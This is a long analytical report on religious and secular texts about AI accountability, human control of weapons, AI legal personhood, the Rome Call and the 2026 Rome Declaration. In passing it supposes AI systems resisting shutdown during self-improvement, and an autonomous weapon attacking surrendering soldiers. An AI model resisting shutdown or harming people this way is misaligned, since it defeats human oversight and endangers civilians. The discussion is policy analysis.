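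The positions differ most on the target list. A person approves every attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon and the bans of 2013 and 2023 do not apply. The officer has given "specific human permission" 200 times, which appears to satisfy Nevins. But Nevins also stresses that Jewish law is exceptionally cautious about the evidence needed to justify killing someone. Nobody can weigh evidence properly in twenty seconds, so the officer would be following the wording of Nevins's rule but ignoring its purpose.

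Pillay's account of meaningful human control, which the World Council of Churches published, would rule out the list more directly, because it requires operators to understand the system fully. An officer who sees a name, an address and a score does not understand why the software chose that person. The encyclical's phrase, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, is "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and an officer who approves whatever appears hardly has effective control. Soka Gakkai International insists that armies must never leave decisions about attacks "solely to machines". A defence ministry could quote that sentence in its own favour, because the machine here does not decide alone, but the organisation's demand for "meaningful human involvement" supports the opposite conclusion.

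If the officer had two hours for each name, the original intelligence, and a lawyer to consult, most of these bodies would have little objection to how he reached his decision. The signatories of the June 2026 statement would still want the army to stop, because they oppose any use of AI for targeting until real control and accountability are possible.

An army could also use the gap between these rules to keep its hunting drone. Engineers could have the drone send an officer a photograph and wait ten seconds for a tap on the screen. With a human in the loop, the drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, so most of the bans would no longer apply. But the officer would know even less about the person in the photograph than the officer who approved the list knew about the people on it.

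## Who is to answer for harm done by an AI system

The religious texts broadly agree that humans remain responsible for what AI systems do, but it is harder to decide which humans are responsible, and for what. If the person in the drone's photograph turns out to be a farmer, the obvious person to blame is the officer who tapped the screen, though he had ten seconds to decide and relied on software that other people had designed, trained, tested and bought.

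### One refusal and four people

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to score claims for the risk of fraud, and a disabled man who has done nothing wrong loses his payment. At least four people contributed:

- The designer decided that the software should learn from past fraud investigations. She told buyers that a high score was only a reason to look more closely.
- The trainer gave it ten years of case files. Investigators had searched some districts much harder than others and so found more fraud there, but nobody had told him.
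- The official who authorised it had seen a test in which it was right 94% of the time.
- The caseworker saw a high score with no reasons attached, and had six minutes for each claim.

Each of the four can offer a partial excuse by pointing to somebody else, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The four may also work for different employers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an "algorithmic supply chain" in which one company supplies a general model, another adapts it, a third runs the platform and a fourth uses the product.

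The official's excuse applies only to systems that work by probability. If the test was accurate, the software will misjudge about 6,000 of every 100,000 claims even when everybody does their job. The official could have known that some honest people would lose their payments, but not that this man would. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work in AI, quotes one who makes the same point, that things are less straightforward because "these are all probabilistic systems". The interviews also showed that people who build or operate AI may not know that their own professions have published ethical guidelines for it.

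### The responsibility gap and its critics

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people trace the error to its designer, or sometimes its owner, because they control how it operates. A machine that learns from experience can do things that nobody programmed, so holding them responsible no longer seems fair, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Matthias concluded that society must either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines.

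Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in a thought experiment retold in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The programmers did not intend the attack, the commander did not order it, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a more ordinary case, in which everyone involved takes reasonable care to foresee failures, but the weapon meets unexpected conditions and attacks indiscriminately.

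Not all philosophers accept that there is a gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think nobody can close it, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with the uncertainty. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage", arguing that a machine cannot bear responsibility, so none can pass to it. It holds designers responsible for the system's architecture, those who deploy it for the setting and the performance targets, and operators for checking its output.

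The "mirage" argument proves less than it seems to. An earthquake cannot bear responsibility either, but that doesn't mean some person is to blame for the damage. An AI system differs from an earthquake because somebody chose to use it. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it may attack surrendering soldiers, and unable to predict when, is already at fault in launching it. But if the weapon had behaved properly in a million realistic tests, it would be much harder to call the launch reckless, and part of the responsibility gap would remain.

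Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the problem of responsibility for AI reduces to two older ones, many hands and the agency of groups. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme supports this view. From 2015 the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients after averaging their yearly income over fortnights. The calculation was simple and used no machine learning, yet it took a royal commission, which reported in 2023, to establish which ministers and officials had done what. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise attribute the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology.

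Danaher argues that a gap in responsibility can sometimes be welcome. When two patients need the last ventilator, any choice is terrible, and a doctor who leaves it to a machine may be spared some of the guilt. The Vatican's ban on delegating treatment decisions would forbid this. *Antiqua et Nova* (no. 111) quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". In the Vatican's view, the doctor's burden is part of treating the patient as a person, so relieving the doctor of it would be a loss.

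### What Leo means by accountability

In no. 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV defines accountability as being able to identify who must explain a decision, justify it and repair any harm. In the welfare case, these duties would probably fall to different people. The software company may be the only one able to explain the score, while the agency has to justify relying on it and can restore the payment from its budget.

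Leo's definition avoids much of the philosophers' dispute because it does not require anyone to find a culprit. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, repeats a common division of the responsibility gap into four: culpability (who deserves blame), moral accountability (who owes an explanation to the people affected), public accountability (who owes one to the public) and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). No. 105 mainly addresses the two kinds of accountability, and adds repair. The disabled man could get everything it calls for even if an inquiry found that all four people had behaved reasonably.

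The encyclical applies a similar standard to credit, hiring and access to services. In a passage quoted by OSV News, a Catholic news agency, Leo wants such decisions to be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". Being able to contest the decision matters most to the man, because an explanation is of little use if nobody has the power to reverse it.

Leo asks in nos. 199–200 for an identifiable chain of responsibility in war and for decisions that people can reconstruct afterwards. After a wrongful strike, investigators should be able to find out who wrote the target description, who approved the latest software update, who launched the weapon and what its sensors detected. By this standard, an army may not use a weapon that keeps no usable record, even if the weapon has never harmed anyone.

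*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a secular text, gives engineers more detailed guidance. It makes auditability a principle for AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on their own. It recommends that developers build in logging of an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs and rejected plans, and that those who deploy the agent protect the logs from tampering, so that "authorised parties" can reconstruct what happened. In a war, the only authorised party might be the army that carried out the strike. Unless outsiders can also read the logs, Leo's requirement would help commanders more than the families of people the weapon killed.

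### How the other texts assign responsibility

In no. 44 of the note, the Vatican departments call it "crucial to be able to identify and define who bears responsibility" for AI processes. They see this as difficult because the systems are opaque and results may become evident only in the medium to long term. Their clauses on developers, managers and users cover all four people in the welfare case but do not divide the responsibility among them. The demand in no. 46 that "all legal entities" remain accountable is more useful to the man. An agency and a software company are both legal entities, so he could complain about either without finding out which employee made the mistake.

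The 2019 evangelical statement goes further in one respect by declaring in Article 3, as Christianity Today quotes it, that God will judge only humanity, on the basis of "our actions and that of the tools we create". This would be a severe standard for designers, since it makes people answer for what their tools do as well as for how carefully they built them. But the article concerns God's judgment, and humanity as a whole cannot be taken to court.

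| Text | Who is responsible | What the man who lost his payment could demand |
|---|---|---|
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026 | Whoever must explain, justify and repair | An explanation, a justification, a way to contest the decision, and repair |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, 2025 | Developers, managers, users and all legal entities | That the agency and the company both answer for the result |
| Evangelical Article 3, 2019 | Humans alone, before God | That nobody blame the software |
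| Conservative Jewish responsum, 2019 | A human, above all in matters of life and death | That some person take responsibility |
| WCC central committee, June 2023 | Left to governments | That his church lobby for regulation and accountability |
| Jerry Pillay's address, 2026 | People, for harm done by weapons | Nothing directly, since the passage is about weapons |
| Fiqh Academy resolution, 2025 | The six conditions name nobody | Honest, documented and transparent use |

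Jewish law has an older model that might help someone harmed by an AI system more than the general principle does. Under Exodus 21, the owner of an ox that gores another ox owes more if he knew the animal tended to gore. Rabbinic law developed this into half damages for the first three incidents and full damages after that, whether or not anyone understands why the ox gored. An agency that kept using its software after three proven errors would be in much the same position as the owner of an ox known to gore.

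### What a record can prove

Most kinds of blame require a good record of what happened. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares logs to an aircraft's "black box", which lets independent analysts reconstruct an accident and find its causes. If the agency kept complete records, they might show that the software gave the man a fraud score of 0.91 and that the caseworker had his file open for forty seconds. Without them, she could say she had read his medical report, and nobody could contradict her.

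Investigators could also find out some of what affected the score, even if nobody could explain the model's internal workings. If the agency had saved the exact version of the model, they could run the man's claim again with only his address changed. A drop in the score from 0.91 to 0.30 would be strong evidence that his district had counted against him.

None of this settles who was at fault. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes evidence of which component caused an output from the division of responsibility among the people involved. Investigators would still need a standard of care to judge whether the caseworker should have spent longer on the file or her manager should have given her fewer than eighty claims a day. The software's log would contain her click but probably not the manager's email about targets, so a partial record can make the last person in the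 chain look guiltier than she was. In the case of the weapon that everybody tested carefully, even a complete record would only confirm that they had all been careful.

### What the law would have to add

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* finds the rule weak for tracing the cause of an AI decision. The EU has deferred the rule to 2 December 2027. The Act's record-keeping requirements for these systems use the word "traceability" once and do not define it. Banks may rely on their existing financial records, which were not designed for such tracing. Companies must keep technical documentation for ten years but in most cases need to keep logs for only six months, so a person who challenged a decision after eight months might find the log gone.

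Compensation depends on the liability rule. Under ordinary negligence law, the injured person must prove that somebody was careless, which is hard when the evidence is inside a company's model. Strict liability removes that burden by making a producer pay for harm from a defective product, however careful the producer was. The EU's revised product liability directive extends this to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it covers only injury and damage to property or data, so someone who lost a benefit would have to use administrative or discrimination law instead.

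Responsibility is even harder to assign in war. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But an autonomous weapon has no criminal intent, so in Sparrow's case there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander committed a crime himself, for example by launching the weapon knowing what it was likely to do. The state may owe compensation for its forces' violations, but injured civilians can rarely sue for it.

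The religious texts include parts of this. Leo's requirement that people be able to reconstruct military decisions amounts to a duty to keep logs, though it sets no retention period. The Vatican departments' clause on legal entities comes closest to a demand for liability, and it would fit either negligence or strict liability. The departments' paragraphs on war propose no new rule of command responsibility, and the evangelicals' Article 3 contains no legal request.

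In an address on 30 October 2026, Leo called for AI decisions to be "examined, challenged when necessary, and accompanied by appropriate remedies for any harm caused", according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). This adds a remedy to the record, and the institutions needed to provide one. Legislators would still have to decide who pays when nobody was careless. Strict liability would be the natural choice for someone who accepts no. 105, because it secures repair without proof of fault.

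### Whether an AI could answer for itself

In the same address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) rejected filling the gap by making AI systems legal persons, as companies already are. He said that giving AI systems rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity. He also quoted his encyclical's statement that AI systems do not know from within what responsibility means.

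The argument about victims does not depend on any view of what AI is. A software company could register its fraud detector as a legal person with a thousand euros in the bank. The disabled man might win his case against the detector and collect almost nothing, while the company kept its profits. Companies already use poorly funded subsidiaries this way, and courts only sometimes make the parent pay.

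*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues the opposite. Some autonomous agents may have no human operator, and their owners may be impossible to find. When such an agent can cause significant harm, the state and injured parties need a way to hold "the AI itself accountable", or an entity associated with it. Maritime law offers a precedent, since a court can seize a ship to satisfy a claim even if the owner is abroad and unknown. Lawmakers could require every registered agent to carry insurance, which would address much of Leo's worry about compensation.

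Legal personality would not satisfy all of no. 105, because an insurer can compensate for the harm but cannot justify the decision to deploy the agent. It might also make people less inclined to look for whoever made that decision. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gave participants in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story. They were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it. The study tested reactions to a story, not to a law, but the result is what Leo would predict. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that blaming an AI can be appropriate. Even if that is right, a court could condemn the weapon's conduct without reducing the commander's blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity.

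The evangelical statement leaves more room than Leo's for treating an AI system as a legal person. Its signatories deny that technology should receive "a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency", but a company can be a legal person without any of these. If the Fiqh Academy carries out the study it recommended, its jurists might let an AI system hold a fund for paying damages while ruling that the people who released the system remain answerable for what it does.

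## Declarations signed jointly with companies, scientists and other religions

The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed with the Pontifical Academy for Life in 2020, also includes among its six principles that a person must answer for what a machine does. A joint declaration needs wording that companies, scientists and other religions will all accept, so a church may have to make it less strict than a statement it issues alone.

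### How a joint declaration works

One organisation or a small group usually writes a joint declaration and then invites others to sign it, so later signatories have little influence over the wording. When Salesforce joined the Rome Call in October 2025, it accepted a text more than five years old.

The Rome Declaration of July 2026, on AI and nuclear weapons, was a more collective effort. Participants worked on it during three days of public panels and closed meetings, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*. One working group dealt with AI regulation, international law and the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China. Closed meetings make compromise easier, but outsiders can't learn which demands the participants dropped and who objected to them.

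Whether a signature commits an organization depends on the capacity in which the person signs. Brad Smith signed the Rome Call as president of Microsoft, so his signature commits the company. The physicist Brian Schmidt signed the Rome Declaration, but his signature does not commit the Australian National University, where he is a professor.

Any monitoring depends on the sponsors, who would have to pay for it and be willing to embarrass organisations they had worked hard to recruit.

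### What the Rome Call asks of its signatories

Five people signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the academy, Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. Vatican News (2024) credits the academy and the RenAIssance Foundation with conceiving and promoting the Call. But according to the Holy See Press Office (2024), Pope Francis established the foundation only in April 2021, so it could not have helped write the original.

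The text covers ethics, education and rights, and ends in six principles. Rome Call's *The call* gives them in a short form that does not spell out particular duties. A company that sells software for screening job applicants could reasonably take them to mean the following:

| Principle | Short wording | A duty the company could draw from it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must be understandable to all | Tell applicants why the software rejected them |
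| Inclusion | No discrimination, because everyone has equal dignity | Make sure that a blind applicant can use it |
| Accountability | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does | Name a person who answers for wrongful rejections |
| Impartiality | AI systems must not follow or create biases | Test whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men |
| Reliability | AI must be reliable | Check that the same application gets the same score twice |
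| Security and privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | Protect the applicants' files and use them for nothing else |

The full text, reproduced in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), says that AI systems must be explainable "in principle", which is a weaker transparency requirement than the short version's. No maker of large language models can meet the short version's requirement, because those models are opaque even to their developers. If every signatory breaks a principle, nobody can use it to identify the ones that behave badly.

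The promise also varies. In the full text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. The Call's website says that signatories "committed to request" AI that serves every person, and further down that they commit to "follow and comply with" the principles. Microsoft could keep the first promise by attending a conference and the second by making a speech, so only the third would affect its products.

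A few passages in the full text of the Call are more definite. It says people must know when they are interacting with a machine, so a company would break the Call if its software phoned customers and pretended to be human. The Call also advocates new regulation for riskier technologies such as facial recognition. It raises a "duty of explanation", which would require AI systems to give people the logic behind a decision, but says only that it will be essential to consider one.

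Rome Call's *Join Us* lists stricter terms for organisations that want to join now. They must not have adopted policies incompatible with the principles, and they must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote the Call to their partners, and report on what they have done. In return they gain visibility and a place in the network. The reporting duty is the closest thing to monitoring, but each organisation reports on itself, and the Call provides for no audit, complaints procedure or expulsion.

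The Rome Call's principles have to suit very different organisations. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, endorsed the Call in 2024. Endorsers since then include a Catholic girls' school in Dallas and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, a Shia Muslim organisation. The chip designer Qualcomm joined in June 2025, according to the Rome Call website. The principle that "AI must be reliable" means choosing software with care at the school, while at Qualcomm it could affect the design of chips in millions of phones.

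### Eleven religions in Hiroshima

The Call's largest religious signing took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants from thirteen nations. The academy organised the event with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interreligious relations. Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders were among the participants in the ceremony in the Peace Memorial Park, and representatives of Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and the Japanese government attended.

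The organisers argued that the Call was now "representative of most people on the planet", because 85% of the world's population identifies with a religion and leaders from all the major religions had signed. A few dozen signatures are weak support for that claim. Most religions have no leader who can sign for all their members, and nobody had asked those members what they thought. A Buddhist leader in Japan, for example, cannot make commitments for a monastery in Thailand or for a Buddhist programmer.

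On the first day, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology in Rome, presented Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, which applies each of the six principles to generative AI. Under transparency, users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, however realistic it is. Under accountability, the addendum calls for standards that certify where digital content came from and whether it is authentic.

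These clauses are easier to break than the originals. A company that released an image generator without any labels would break the transparency clause, and anyone could show this by making a picture. Other parts remain as general as before, such as the reliability clause, which calls only for "special attention" to how robust the systems are.

The organisers also presented a Hiroshima Appeal. According to their summary, it repeats that people should use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet, and urges the international community to settle disputes peacefully so that all armed conflicts stop immediately. Ending all wars is a far bigger goal than banning one kind of weapon, but it is easier to endorse because signatories aren't expected to achieve it.

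The Rome Call, the addendum and the organisers' summary of the appeal do not mention autonomous weapons. The Call comes closest in a sentence about digital security, which describes AI systems as possible tools to "build and maintain international peace".

In a message that Paglia read aloud to the participants, published as Francis (2024) in *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, Pope Francis repeated his call to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban them. He had made this call to the G7 a month earlier, and he asked the participants to remind the world of it, "united as brothers and sisters". The document they signed does not include that demand. The organisers' press release quoted a different part of his message, about what cultures and religions can contribute to the regulation of AI.

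The omission of a ban on autonomous weapons may have an innocent explanation. The organisers could hardly reopen a text that Microsoft and IBM had signed four years earlier, and the addendum was about generative AI. But the appeal was new, and a city destroyed by an atomic bomb was an obvious place to ask for a ban. Companies with military customers might have found such a clause awkward. Without one, a Rome Call signatory that supplied software for an autonomous weapon could say it had broken no promise.

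Scientists were more direct in an appeal issued around the Vatican's World Meeting on Human Fraternity in September 2025. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked that AI systems never make life-or-death decisions, in war or elsewhere. They signed as individuals and aimed the demand at governments and companies that had not signed.

### The Rome Declaration of July 2026

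More than 200 people met from 14 to 16 July 2026 for the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. They spent the first two days on the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo and finished at Rome's city hall. Their declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), sets out six principles, which contain several specific demands:

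- no automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and a treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems;
- AI developers should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and be liable if the models do not follow them;
- nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement, unless people can monitor the systems and halt them;
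- governments, companies and international organisations should make a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI possible, with verification and with evaluations inside and outside the companies;
- nuclear states should check whether AI could manipulate their forces, give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, and negotiate the elimination of all nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

The demand about self-improvement is closer to a usable safety rule than anything in *Antiqua et Nova* or the Southern Baptist resolution. The signatories name a particular activity and ask governments to forbid it unless the system can be stopped. But they give nobody the job of judging whether it can, so a company could point to a shutdown procedure it had never tried on a system capable of resisting shutdown. The signatories ask for external evaluations elsewhere in the declaration but do not require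 them here.

The word "reckless" causes a similar difficulty, since every nuclear state will consider its own use of AI careful. The rule about the final decision is clearer, but a government could follow it and still give a president only four minutes to respond to a computer warning of a 97% chance of incoming missiles. Nikita Gryazin suggests a better test in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He writes that decision-makers should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. He also notes that the Nobel laureates' earlier declaration, issued in Chicago in 2025, had more specific proposals for keeping human control and preserving time to decide.

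The Rome Declaration has no clause on autonomous weapons, although its announced title suggested one. ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, a republished Vatican Media report, calls it a declaration for peace "in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons". That phrase does not appear in the assembly's text or in the copy that The Elders, a group of former world leaders, published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The signatories do ask for restraint in AI's "most destabilizing applications", which a government could interpret as either including or excluding autonomous weapons.

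The participants had discussed autonomous weapons. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that helped to run the assembly, lists them among the panel topics. A few hours before the signing, Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the idea of machines deciding to kill "repugnant", according to IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026). At the ceremony, Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the pope's vicar for the diocese of Rome, said that decisions about life and death must remain under "full, responsible, and meaningful human control".

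Reina's sentence would have made a good clause in the declaration, but it was only part of a speech. Diplomats in Geneva who wanted to show that Nobel laureates supported a ban on autonomous weapons could cite the declaration's announced title but nothing in its text.

### Who signed, and what the Church did

Reports differ on who signed the Rome declaration. Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* (2026) says that more than 200 people signed, while Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, count over a dozen Nobel laureates. The Australian National University also describes the signatories as the laureates who attended. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) says that more than 200 participants "affirmed" the text. Probably all the participants adopted it and the laureates signed it. Aleteia's count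 of 30 laureates includes organisations that have won the prize, which would explain why fewer than 30 people signed.

The difference matters because about 20 of the participants were leading figures in AI, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If only laureates signed, most of the participants who build advanced AI did not. None of these accounts describes a company as a signatory, so on these accounts OpenAI made no promise about self-improving systems, even if someone from OpenAI attended and agreed with the declaration.

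The Church did more than host the assembly. Taboada and Torres Fonseca's *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (2026) names the Domus Communis Foundation as the main organiser. The foundation's president is Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, who presented the Holy See's case against autonomous weapons to the UN in 2014, when he was an archbishop. Other accounts give secular groups more credit. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) says that a doctors' organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, initiated the assembly with an existing group of laureates, and that the Vatican hosted it. It attributes the choice of host to the Church's support for abolishing nuclear weapons and to Leo's encyclical.

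Catholic prelates were among those who adopted the Rome Declaration, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration*. Their adoption did not make it Church teaching. Catholics owe the declaration no religious submission, even where it quotes the pope, and the Holy See's diplomats do not have to defend it in treaty talks.

Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that the organisers knew the declaration would need follow-up. In it, the signatories support the UN's scientific panel on AI and ask for research into new international institutions. But they set no deadline for reporting on their demands and assign nobody to track them.

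### Broad wording and its cost

Broad wording is defensible. Two competing technology companies, a UN agency and a government minister accepted the same principles in the Rome Call before most people had heard of generative AI. Some companies would probably not have signed if it had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. An engineer at a company that signed can at least quote the principles to a manager as commitments the company has made.

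A broad agreement can also lead to a strict one. In 1985, governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that committed them to keep meeting but did not oblige them to cut any chemical. Over the next two years, scientists learned more about how bad the damage was, and in 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. The Hiroshima addendum was a step in this direction, since it made the Rome Call more precise about generative AI. But it did not appoint anyone to check whether signatories label what their systems produce.

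The drawback of a vague promise is that a signatory can hardly break it. Under a 2005 European Union directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a code of conduct that a company claims to follow can count as misleading consumers, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable, not merely aspirational. "AI must be reliable" would probably fail that test, while a promise to tell people when they are dealing with a machine might pass.

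A strictly worded declaration changes little if its signatories do not do what it prohibits. The civil society statement of June 2026, which had 226 signatories, explicitly asked for a halt to AI in military targeting. But churches and human rights groups do not select bombing targets, so none of them had to stop doing anything. The Rome Call's signatories do build AI systems, but its principles leave them a great deal of freedom. In both cases the number of signatures is weak evidence of commitment, because one signature from a company that would lose a contract by keeping its word is better evidence than a hundred from organisations with nothing to give up.

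Sponsors could keep the broad text and add optional clauses. Every signatory of the Rome Call would accept the six principles, and each company would also have to state publicly whether it would refuse to supply software for weapons that select and attack people by themselves. Companies that did not commit to refusing would still belong to the network. Some would no doubt prefer not to join, and the sponsors would have to accept a shorter list of signatories.

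### Leo's call for institutions

On 30 October 2026 the Pontifical Academy for Life brought AI researchers and other experts to the Vatican for a meeting that it sponsored with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it gave the Vatican's own AI commission a chance to talk to specialists. Leo thanked the participants for their proposals and said that they seemed to share a certain unease about how AI was developing. Leo XIV then made five points:

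- AI's future is not predetermined, so people have a responsibility to guide its uses, change them and sometimes refuse them.
- Machines are tools and not persons, and should not have legal personality.
- People must never delegate certain decisions to machines, and those about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control.
- Everyone should share in AI's benefits, especially those most in need.
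- The world already knows many of the right ethical principles and now needs institutions that can put them into practice.

In his first point, Leo also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly predict or control. A company could use that comparison when deciding whether to release a model, but Leo did not say how much uncertainty would be too much.

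Leo's third point covers more than weapons. His examples were putting a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, which risks reducing that person to a piece of data. He also encouraged the governments that would meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. He made this request both on social media and in this formal address, where the audience included people outside the Church.

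Leo called the fifth point perhaps the most urgent. He was speaking at a meeting organised by the academy that had launched the Rome Call, a list of principles, six years earlier. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight, clear ways of holding people accountable and, above all, effective international institutions.

An institution would also make broad wording less of a problem. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids "inhuman or degrading treatment" without defining it, and that phrase is as general as anything in the Rome Call. But the European Court of Human Rights has spent decades deciding how it applies to overcrowded prison cells and people facing deportation, and its judgments legally bind governments. A body with similar powers could decide whether a hiring program was reliable enough, or whether giving a person four minutes and a screen amounted to human control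 of a nuclear weapon.

Companies and governments might be much slower to sign the six principles if someone else could decide what they meant. A voluntary body could judge only those that agreed to it, and the least careful developers would have the most reason to refuse. Governments would have to create the body by treaty or law for it to cover those developers. The Holy See revived a proposal of this kind three weeks later in Geneva, for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence.

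## Influence on treaties and national laws

It is hard to tell how much religious institutions have influenced treaties and national laws on AI. Governments agreed in Geneva to start writing rules for autonomous weapons three weeks after Leo XIV urged them to move toward a ban. But they had been discussing the subject for 13 years, and the UN, the Red Cross and dozens of states had wanted binding rules since before Leo became pope. Many national AI laws contain something a church has asked for, but other people had usually asked for it too.

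### What would count as influence

A religious text that influenced a treaty or a law would probably leave at least one of these signs:

- the treaty or law uses a phrase or rule that appeared first in the religious text;
- an official with a say in the decision names the text as a reason for it;
- a government or legislator changes sides after a religious appeal;
- the result would have been unlikely without the text.

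Each sign of influence can mislead. The phrase "human dignity" in a new AI law is almost no evidence of church influence, because it has been in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights since 1948. A link would be much more likely if the law required "self-aware" human control, since Pope Leo uses that expression and lawyers don't. A minister who quotes the pope may only be courting Catholic voters, and a senator may change sides because an election is near. The last sign, that the result would have been different without the churches, matters most, but nobody can observe it. The best substitute is to ask who else wanted the result, when they started asking for it, and what they could offer or withhold.

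Evidence that a church had access to legislators is easier to find than evidence that it influenced a law, but access alone doesn't prove influence. A church can hardly influence a law if no legislator will meet its bishops, but a legislator can meet them and still vote as planned.

The AI for Good summit, a UN event, included a panel on the encyclical. According to the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, Archbishop Balestrero moderated it, and the speakers included a co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board and the founder of an investment firm. One participant thanked Pope Leo for his message to the summit. The speakers represented groups that the Holy See had consulted while preparing the encyclical, so the panel is better evidence that experts influenced the pope than that he influenced them.

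### What the Holy See can do in the treaty talks

The Holy See is a permanent observer at the UN General Assembly and has no vote there (CathNews, 2023). It has more power in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where it is one of 128 parties and can propose wording.

Religious organisations without a seat depend on governments' goodwill to speak. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare the review conference, Russia argued that the rules do not automatically let non-governmental organisations speak in plenary sessions. It agreed to hear them on that occasion only if they kept to their specialities and did not accuse any government, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the general debate. Such an objection could prevent the World Council of Churches and Soka Gakkai International from speaking,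 but not the Holy See, which has a seat.

Because the CCW works by consensus, the Holy See could also block a text it considered too weak. This power is most useful to governments that would be content without an agreement, such as Russia, which loses little if the talks fail. The Holy See would lose the rules it has been requesting for years. Panama complained at the same meeting that some parties were using consensus "as a power of a veto".

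Under Article 8 of the treaty, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference on it if a majority agrees. Panama and Palestine raised this possibility in September.

The Holy See has played a larger part in weapons talks outside the CCW. It belonged to the small group of governments, led by Norway, that steered the negotiations for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Such a group decides when to meet and what text to discuss, so its members' influence is fairly easy to trace. In the current talks, Brazil, Norway and Ireland did much of this organising. They drafted a joint statement for 47 states that asked for negotiations based on the expert group's results. Brazil delivered it in the group's final week.

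### What the experts kept and removed

The Group of Governmental Experts finished its report in the first week of September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Accounts of the date differ, but the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gave it as Friday 4 September. He presented the report at the preparatory meeting's session on autonomous weapons.

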